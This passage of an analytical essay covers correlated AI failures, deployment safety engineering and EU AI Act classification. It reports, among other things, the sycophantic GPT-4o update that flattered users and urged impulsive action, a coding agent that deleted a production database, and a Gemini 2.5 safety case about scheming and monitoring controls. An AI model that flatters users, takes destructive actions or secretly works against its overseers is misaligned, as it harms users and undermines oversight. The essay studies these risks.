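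When failures are rare, β is close to the correlation between the failures of any two deployments. Studies of correlated errors therefore give a rough idea of β's size, though most use tasks on which models fail often.

### How often models make the same mistake

Engineers had this problem with human programmers long before they had it with AI. One way to make software safer is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, which works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticised Perrow's placements, tested this with 27 programmers at two universities. They ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

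Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

The most common faults were in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages by different companies' models.

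Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. Voting thus removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not misunderstandings that most of the group shared.

Other researchers have studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that it can leave employers with worse hires, and Creel and Hellman warned in 2022 that one algorithm could exclude the same person everywhere. Having employers use different models helps only if the models make different mistakes.

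Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

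Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and human students would presumably also tend to pick those. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. This problem affects their comparison between pairs of models less. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

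They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a fuller version of the market, where each employer could hire only one person, a single shared model gave the applicants who found work the best matches on average, because the favoured ones had several offers to choose from. Employers did best with the newest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of being more alike than a random selection.

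Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, came to a partly different conclusion about strong models. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests the programs failed. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts that they share

E = F₁F₂ / T

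failures. Two programs that fail 4 and 5 tests out of 10 should have 2 failures in common. On average, about 66 per cent of the pairs for a problem had significantly more than predicted, and the overlap was larger on extreme inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed.

Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models were more alike. The two studies measure different things. A strong model might fail different tests from its rivals but still choose the same plausible answer on questions they all get wrong.

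Forecasting studies report even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These figures somewhat overstate how alike the models are, because an error here is the difference between the forecast and what happened, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

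*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) handles a similar difficulty more carefully. Its 15 small models estimated quantities, some of them extremely large, and their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. Measures that give less weight to the extreme questions reduced the correlation to between 0.64 and 0.67. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families, which doesn't fit well with the effect of shared architecture that Kim and colleagues found.

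For copies of one model, the most direct figure comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which had agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Errors of agents running the same model had a correlation ρ of about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4. The ten-agent market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment showed no detectable benefit from the other nine agents.

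If a correlation of 0.68 carried over to rare failures, β would be about 0.68, and the chance that three deployments with p = 0.01 all fail on the same input would be about 0.007, compared with 0.001 when β is 0.1. Nobody has shown that it does, since the correlation was measured on agents that were wrong about a third of the time. Still, a β of 0.1 looks too low for copies of one model that receive the same input.

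### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts the number of active users at 500 million.

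The update was a case of shared dependence, since it reached people who had not installed anything or changed an instruction. The coupling was tight in that respect, but a flattering answer does harm more slowly than a deleted database, and most people have time to reconsider before they act on it. A person in a crisis may not have that time, and OpenAI was concerned about users' mental health.

A change in a model's manner is harder to notice than an outage because it produces no error messages, and OpenAI took three days to start reversing the one that made its model flattering. The reversal then spread through the same shared model as the fault. If millions of people had each maintained a separate copy, some would probably have kept the flattering version for months. A score for tight coupling omits this advantage because it measures only how quickly trouble spreads, not how quickly a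 repair does.

Deployments of a model can also share less than its name suggests. Willison (2025) describes the model in ChatGPT as a custom version of GPT-4o that had received five major updates since its launch. A company that had built its product on a different version would presumably not have received this update.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported that users in the United States alone filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT.

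Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific Time, and recorded a second period of errors later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that affected several Claude models and the connection that other companies' products use. That problem ended by 9:16 a.m. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

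Neither Xinhua nor CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported a confirmed common cause. The outages may have overlapped by coincidence, or the services may share something their customers cannot see.

ChatGPT is a natural substitute for a company that uses Claude, and having it ready would normally loosen the coupling. On that morning, a company that tried to switch might have found both services failing. If the overlap was a coincidence, the company can reasonably keep the same plan. If the cause was a shared computing centre, the two services have a higher β than one would expect from their separate brands, and the company would need a different kind of fallback, such as staff who can do the work or a small model on its own computers.

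Deployments can also depend on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that using different models does not prevent a common failure if they all consult one corrupted database. Three hospitals with different models could make the same dosing error if all the models looked up doses in the same faulty table.

### Perrow on Windows

In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011), Perrow discusses a general-purpose component, the Microsoft Windows operating system, in power stations, chemical plants and other critical infrastructure. He argued that designers cannot foresee how people will use a program or which other programs it will interact with, which is also true of general-purpose AI models.

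Perrow's main complaint was that Microsoft built its software with an integrated design rather than a modular one. In a modular design, the parts of a program affect each other only through a few fixed connections, so a fault tends to stay in one part. An integrated design has fewer barriers between parts. It is often cheaper and faster to build, but he thought it made software more complex and more tightly coupled. In his view, the programs that control industrial machinery were mostly reliable until companies linked them to office computers running Windows. A small part of the software could then compromise the rest.

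Security specialists Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) had already warned in *CyberInsecurity* about so many computers running Windows, which they compared to farmers all growing one crop. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to run the same system. Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers protect against random faults but not against a weakness they all share, and that only a mixture of systems would limit the damage.

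By 2011, Perrow was asking why there had not been far more crashes, thefts and ruined equipment if about 90 per cent of operating systems came from one company. He answered that the operating system is only one part of a larger system. People ran Windows with millions of different combinations of antivirus software, networks, firewalls and servers, so a worm that got into some computers failed to get into others. He called this "an inescapable modularity". He nevertheless ended the essay by warning that almost all of America's critical infrastructure was ripe for a normal accident.

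One of his examples shows a limit to this answer. Perrow's 2008 draft of *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* describes how Skype, an internet telephone service with 220 million subscribers, failed for two days in August 2007. Microsoft released its Windows updates on a fixed day each month, and so many Skype users downloaded them at once that Skype's servers were overwhelmed, which exposed a bug that had been dormant for four years. The users' computers were no doubt as varied as Perrow later said, but that variety didn't protect Skype because the computers all followed the same update schedule.

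### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an invalid configuration file for Falcon Sensor, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The file made Windows computers crash, and because Falcon Sensor runs during startup, they crashed again when they restarted. This disabled 8.5 million machines, according to an article in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. They belonged to airlines, hospitals, payment companies and emergency telephone services, among others.

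These organisations surely had the variety of networks, firewalls and servers that Perrow described, but it did not help them. A worm has to get past each computer's own defences, so differences between computers slow it down. Perrow's answer applies to faults like this, which spread from one user to another. CrowdStrike's file went directly from the supplier to each customer, through a channel that they had all agreed to trust.

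Variety did limit the failure in other ways. Computers that ran another operating system or a different company's security software kept working. Some organisations also had traditional loose coupling. The airline Ryanair, for example, boarded passengers using paper lists.

The article in ;login: discusses whether all the hospitals in a region should use the same software, because neighbouring hospitals cannot help each other if their systems fail together. This is the problem of the 200 offices and the typing agency, with much more at stake. A hospital could have an excellent plan for sending patients to its neighbours when its own systems fail, and the region could still have no plan for all its hospitals failing at once.

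CrowdStrike apparently sent the file to the whole world at once, and it gave customers no control over the timing. The article recommends sending such files to a few machines first. A fault this severe usually appears within minutes, so even a short delay would have saved most of the computers. The delay would also leave customers exposed to new attacks for a little longer. The article leaves open whether this was a normal accident. By Perrow's definitions it looks more like a component failure that tight coupling spread, a pattern the author had seen before, because a single bad file did the damage by a route engineers already knew about.

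### Whether varied deployments protect each other

Deployments of an AI model are at least as varied as Windows computers were. They differ in their instructions, tools, permissions and checks, and this variety protects against similar errors. If the same misjudgement occurs in deployments A and C, the clerk in A corrects a sentence, while C loses a database. Instructions can also prevent the error itself, as the operator's note did in Anthropic's replays with Claude Opus 4.7.

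Deployments differ in what surrounds the model, but they share the weaknesses inside it. Two hospitals with different firewalls may send the same doctor's abbreviation to the same model and get the same wrong dose. Judging by the programming experiments, switching one hospital to another company's model would make their errors only partly independent.

Perrow's answer is weakest where deployments depend on the same provider. An outage affects every deployment that relies on the provider's service, whatever instructions the deployment has been given. A business can avoid sudden updates by staying on a fixed version of the model, but it then also misses fixes, and the provider may eventually withdraw that version from everyone on the same date.

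Direct interaction could weaken his answer further. Perrow accepted that all computers need a few common standards to communicate, but he thought they depended on each other much less beyond those standards. Agents that exchange ordinary language need little else in common. One company's agent can read a misleading message from another's even if the companies share no software, so differences in software are less of a barrier than they were for worms.

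Providers can limit the harm from a bad update without making the deployments more varied. If the provider serving the 200 insurance offices sent each new version to ten of them and waited two days before sending it to the rest, a bad update would leave only ten offices looking for typists, and the agency could supply them all. An outage at the provider's only computing centre would still stop all 200.

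## How to assess a component before its uses are known

A company that sells a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it when most customers have not yet decided how to use it. Suppliers of car parts have a similar problem, because they often design a part before they know which vehicles it will go into. Safety engineers have developed a method that lets the supplier do some of the safety work in advance and the vehicle's manufacturer finish it.

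### Safety elements out of context

The method is part of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Normally, engineers start with the vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), a guideline to the standard, uses the example of an airbag, where one hazard is that it inflates when there has been no crash. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could control it. The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then design the system to prevent the hazard. They might use two accelerometers facing in different directions and two firing circuits, so that the airbag inflates only if both circuits close.

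A supplier who makes a part for many vehicles can't start with the vehicle, because it may not exist yet. The standard lets the supplier assume a vehicle and develop the part as a "safety element out of context". Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues show how this works in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Their example is software for a wheel loader, a construction machine with a lifting arm. The software moves the arm to a preset position when the operator presses a button.

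The researchers first assumed a design for the rest of the machine, including the hydraulics, the operator's lever and a sensor for the arm's angle. Then they assumed what could go wrong. The arm might move unintentionally, which is dangerous in traffic or near bystanders. The software might also keep driving the arm while the hydraulics leak, and the leaking oil could catch fire. From these hazards they derived six safety requirements, five at level B and one at level A. One requires the arm to stop within 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees, of the preset position.

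They wrote down how the software would meet these requirements as a set of contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the machine with a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. Some contracts apply to every machine. For example, the integrator, which is the company that builds the software into a machine, must set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and the software then switches itself off above that limit. Other contracts apply only to some machines. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics add an error of at most 0.01, and the software's own command adds at most another 0.01, the arm will stop within

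0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 radians

of its target. The supplier tests the software, attaches the results to the contracts and gives everything to the integrator. The document that lists the constraints on using such a part, and the work the integrator still has to do, is called a safety manual, according to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*.

The integrator then checks each assumption against the real machine. Šljivo and colleagues did this for two loaders that use the same software. The larger one works on closed construction sites, moves slowly and does jobs that need little precision. If its arm stops in slightly the wrong place, nobody is in danger, so accuracy is no longer a safety requirement, only a matter of quality. The smaller loader raises its arm twice as fast and often works outside construction sites, on jobs that need more precision. The same software fault is a hazard there,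 so this loader needed a better angle sensor and a way to detect errors in the stored position.

The method is hard to apply even to parts with only a few uses. According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), engineers should verify such a part in every possible configuration or justify leaving some out. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe an electric motor for cars that one of them advised on. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. They found that dealing with all these possibilities was more complex than analysing one actual design.

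### Software levels in aviation

In aviation, engineers assess the aircraft before they assign its software a level. They ask what would happen if a function failed, and the severity of the result determines the level of the software that performs that function. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the levels run from A, for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The higher levels require much more evidence.

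A software level therefore describes a program's role in a particular aircraft. The same program could be level A in one aircraft and a lower level in another where the pilots could easily do without it. A car-part supplier who assumes a level in advance is guessing the result of such an assessment, and the integrator has to confirm the guess.

*ATRIUM* (2020) notes that ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, requires engineers to track the assumptions behind their design decisions, while the automotive standard ISO 26262 does not require this for early assumptions about a vehicle's architecture. Such a record helps someone reusing a design years later see which parts of the old system it depended on.

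### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's rules did not prevent a serious failure of this kind at Boeing, which *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes largely to business pressure. Boeing added a subsystem called MCAS to the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. Two crashes killed 346 people, and authorities grounded the fleet for well over a year.

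One difference was that the tanker's version compared two of the sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, while the 737 MAX's version relied on one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. The tanker's record was good evidence about a subsystem that compares two sensors. If Boeing had listed the two-sensor comparison as an assumption and checked it against the new aircraft, the mismatch would have been obvious.

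*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island among system failures, its term for what Perrow called system accidents.

A good record is still some evidence that a component is safe. ISO 26262 allows manufacturers to argue that a part is "proven in use", and the worked example in ISO's guideline includes an analysis of what has changed since the period the record covers. A company that gives a general-purpose model new tools needs to do the same analysis. The safety training of the Claude 4 models, for example, had been good enough for conversation but proved inadequate when the models acted as agents.

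### What carries over to a general-purpose model

A model developer could adopt much of this method. It could assume a deployment, test the model in it and publish the assumptions. But it could never test every configuration. Ten optional tools alone allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the customer's instructions could be almost anything with each.

The developer also lacks a complete specification to test against. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether an arm stops within 0.04 radians, but there is no similar test for whether a model is helpful or gives sensible advice. A hospital that uses the model to draft discharge letters can fill some of this gap by requiring every drug and dose in a letter to match the patient's prescription record. The specification is then fairly complete for that part of the job, but not for the model.

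Running more tests only helps up to a point. If a component passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate p is below the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly p = 3/n. To show that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a single failure. McDermid and colleagues give one in a million as a typical target in traditional safety engineering. In tests of AI models, by contrast, attempts to get round the safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and nobody can ensure this before the uses are known.

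Engineers have faced a similar problem with off-the-shelf software that they could not fully inspect. They relied on it as little as possible and surrounded it with simpler components, called guards, that catch its errors. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same for AI, because they think it is not yet feasible to understand an AI component well enough to trust it with anything critical. The alternative is to try to make the AI itself trustworthy, and they expect most systems to need some of both.

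The hospital could use an ordinary program as a guard to compare the doses in each letter with the prescription record and hold back any letter that didn't match. Engineers could check this program thoroughly, and the hospital would have to assume very little about the model for this kind of error. But the program couldn't judge whether the advice in a letter made sense, because that requires understanding language. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar limit with self-driving cars, where a guard may itself need AI to recognise what is on the road.

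### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call safety work on general-purpose models "upstream" and safety work on particular uses "downstream". Downstream work starts with the hazards of the place where the model is used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can push, because it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. For the same robot in a factory, the more important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomous functions before they approach it.

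Upstream work starts with what the model can do. Developers test, for example, whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they add safeguards if its abilities pass a threshold. McDermid and colleagues point out that an ability is not a hazard in the traditional sense. A model that can acquire more computing power could use it to do harm, but also to produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) similarly separates the model from its use and context, and argues that the use should decide which risks matter.

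McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream researchers could describe the general ways models go wrong, and downstream engineers could work out what each would mean in their setting. One example is distributional shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike its training data. If a self-driving car trained in France will drive in Germany, engineers could ask whether the road signs differ and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size.

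Chemical engineers do something similar in a hazard and operability study, where they apply a fixed list of prompts to each flow in a plant. The prompts also work fairly well for a discharge letter. The model might leave out a drug (omission), add one that nobody prescribed (commission), state too high a dose (too much) or name the wrong drug (other than). McDermid and colleagues admit that their proposal is speculative. A deviation is easier to define for a system with a narrow purpose, because people know what it should do.

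They also sketch a safety case that would combine the two kinds of work. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. In theirs, one module covers the general-purpose model, including its tests and safeguards. Other modules cover the model as adapted to one purpose, the whole system it works in, and ethical questions such as fairness and privacy. In principle, a hospital could take the first module from the developer and write the others itself.

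### A safety case for Gemini 2.5

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse a developer's safety case in roughly this way. Google DeepMind had argued, in a published safety case for Gemini 2.5, that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. Barrett and colleagues imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write some of the robots' code.

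The developer's case was of limited use to RobotCorp. Google DeepMind had claimed only that the model was safe inside Google, assuming Google's own oversight was in place. As the researchers put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep any losses below $10 million. Some of the tests were also deliberately less realistic than real work, and extra tools or memory might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked.

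The team had to build most of RobotCorp's argument themselves. They restricted the agent to writing product code, added controls to monitor that code, and included changes to the robots to limit the damage if harmful code got through. They also changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. The safety claim would cover three months, and if Google replaced Gemini 2.5 with a newer version, the agent could not merge code until RobotCorp had checked the new version.

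Even this more specific analysis missed some risks. When the team compared it with a report on insider threats, they realised they had not considered whether the agent might influence employees or help a malicious person get into the company's systems. The exercise was small, with a core team of four working for 12 weeks, and nobody built the controls or collected evidence that they worked. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what is missing from developers' safety cases than of whether customers can supply it.

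### Where risk arises and where to reduce it

RobotCorp's difficulties would probably not surprise Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their essay on model safety in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about whether a model is safe are meaningless without a specified context. They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model. Against phishing, for instance, they recommend email scanners, because a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

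Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some of their points were important and others were wrong. He argued that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the system or deployment, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples mainly show where risk arises, and O'Keefe is writing about where people should reduce it, which can be a different place. Cigarette lighters are especially dangerous in homes with small children, but manufacturers make the lighters themselves child-resistant because they can't count on every parent to lock them away. Risk can also arise in a component and be reduced in the system around it. The coding agent at PocketOS made a bad decision, but Railway could limit the harm from such decisions by delaying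 deletions, without any change to the model.

In a later correction to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor move closer to O'Keefe. They had originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader persuaded them that it was a good example of the rule, because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, since this burdens legitimate users much less than a ban on emails would. In this case, they accept that the model is a reasonable place to reduce the risk even though the risk depends on context.

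Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the "least cost avoider" principle, which in law places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose a model misreads a drug abbreviation. The developer could correct this for £200,000, or each hospital could spend £500 on its own check. If 2,000 hospitals use the abbreviation, their checks would cost £1 million, so the developer should fix the model. If only 100 hospitals use it, adding the checks would be cheaper, at £50,000. This assumes that both remedies work equally well and that every hospital adds the check. If some hospitals are likely to forget, the case for fixing the model is stronger.

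A measure also has to stay in place. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the available measures into changes to the training data, changes to the model itself, and controls on the deployed system. People who download a model and run it themselves can remove the controls around it and train it to stop refusing requests. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering the training data, which is harder to undo. One filter removed about 10 per cent of the data with little effect on most benchmarks, and the resulting safeguard resisted tampering. For downloadable models, there is therefore a good case for acting at the model level even if the harm depends on what users do.

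Narayanan and Kapoor expected their argument to apply less to accidents than to misuse. Anthropic's tests support this, because models behaved very differently in the same simulated situations. A hospital can reduce its risk by choosing a better model as well as by checking letters more carefully.

### What a developer could tell its customers

The most convenient safety case for customers would show that a model cannot cause serious harm in any deployment. Barrett and colleagues expect this to become impossible for the most capable models. A safety case could instead show that a model is so well aligned that it would not cause harm anywhere, but they know of none that does. They recommend that developers supply the kind of information that comes with parts in other safety-critical industries: the conditions under which the safety claims hold, the model's known failure modes, and test results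 for a particular configuration.

For a model that drafts discharge letters, this might look as follows.

| | The developer states | The hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed use | A doctor reads every letter, and the model cannot change patient records | Whether doctors have time to read the letters, and what the model can access |
| Known fault | The model misreads one drug abbreviation in 20 per cent of the letters that contain it | How many of its letters contain the abbreviation |
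| Limits of the assessment | The results apply to one version of the model, in English, with no other tools | Whether the version, language or tools have changed |

This information is more useful to the hospital than a position on Perrow's chart. The assumed uses still relate to the chart, because they show which part of the model's range the evidence covers. Suppose the developer assumes that a person reviews anything that would be hard to undo. In the earlier example, the insurance office and the company with the isolated coding agent meet this condition. The company that lets its agent write to the live database does not, so it would know in advance that the developer's results did not apply to it.

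The hospital can combine the information about faults with its own records. If uᵢ is the share of its letters that are of type i, and qᵢ is the model's failure rate on letters of that type, the overall failure rate is

F = u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + … + uₙqₙ

Suppose the model fails on 20 per cent of letters that contain the abbreviation and 0.1 per cent of all others. If 1 per cent of a hospital's letters contain it, the model will make about 3 errors in every 1,000 letters. If 30 per cent contain it, the model will make about 61. The developer can measure the failure rates, but only the hospital knows its mix of letters. The hospital's instructions may also change the failure rates, so the developer needs to publish the instructions it used in its tests.

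Developers could use the assumptions to avoid responsibility. For example, a company might assume that nobody uses its model for medical work while selling it to hospitals. Developers also have little incentive to look for problems they can't fix. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about misuse and recommend that outside organisations lead the testing. The same reasoning seems to apply to accidents.

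An assessment's limits matter more for a model than for an electric motor, because both the developer and the customer can easily change the system after the sale. A fixed expiry date, like RobotCorp's three months, prompts people to look for changes they may have missed. The developer can announce a new version of the model, but it can't see whether the hospital's doctors have started approving letters without reading them. The hospital could check by occasionally putting a wrong dose in a draft, counting how many doctors notice, and stopping the letter before it reaches the patient.

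## What laws classify: models, uses or developers

Developers have little reason to tell customers about faults they can't fix, so a hospital may learn of them only if the law requires disclosure. Lawmakers who want to require it have to decide what triggers the duty and who bears it. The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for particular uses of AI and another for the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train very large models, while Colorado regulates automated decisions about people.

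### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the product. The second is to have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

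Only specific uses within these areas count. In insurance, for example, the list includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health policies, but not writing letters to policyholders.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, call intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for the uses in Annex III. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so the class depends mostly on documents written before any customer has set the system up.

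Adding a person who approves every output does not lower a system's risk class. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what a system is for, and it treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid the rules. This is sensible if reviewers tend to stop reviewing, as many users of Claude Code did with experience. If an approval step exempted a system, providers would have a reason to add one that nobody took seriously. But the approach also puts a system that acts immediately in the same class as one whose recommendations wait a week for a committee.

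Under Article 6, the reviewer's role can affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decisions, or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A system that sorts university applications by level of study could qualify, but one that scores the applicants could not. Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt.

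In the draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they influence a decision about someone, and it applies this to agents that act through linked steps. A recruiter could not avoid the rules by having one agent summarise the applications, another score them and a third write the rejections. A function can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from the rest and feeds nothing important into the decision. A connection between two components can therefore change how the law classifies a system, much as it can change the system's position on Perrow's chart. But the Commission considers how the connection influences the decision, not whether it could carry a fault from one component to the other.

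General-purpose assistants fit this scheme badly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, notes that their purpose and risk class can be hard to determine. The European Commission proposes to look at everything the provider publishes. Under this proposal, an assistant counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant screening job applicants.

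Applied strictly, this would make the assistant high-risk even in an office that uses it only for letters, while an identical assistant from a company that advertised more carefully would not be high-risk.

### Turning an assistant to a high-risk use

Suppose the insurance office in deployment A uses an assistant sold for writing letters, and starts using it to assess applicants for life insurance and suggest their premiums. That use is in Annex III, so the system becomes high-risk. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the office becomes the system's provider and takes on a provider's duties, even if it has never trained a model or written any software.

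The original company is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The Act therefore requires much of what Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to supply with a model.

The duty does not apply if the original company clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious company therefore has a good reason to rule out such uses. If the insurance office used the assistant to set premiums despite such a restriction, it would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to learn about the assistant's faults. This is arguably fair to the company, which did not choose the use, but it does little for the people applying for insurance.

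Another paragraph of Article 25 covers companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even under an open-source licence. This requirement could help the insurance office, though a small customer with a standard subscription is not in a strong position to negotiate.

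The use can also change gradually. An office might first let the assistant suggest wording, then have it summarise each application, and later ask it which applicants look risky. CERRE advises companies to work out in advance which changes would trigger new duties. If no one in the office does this, the office could become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

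A separate chapter of the Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models. All of them have some duties, and those whose models have "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two grounds for putting a model in this class. Either it has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of training. For most language models, a common approximation is

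C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and falls into the class. Nothing in the calculation depends on what people do with the model afterwards.

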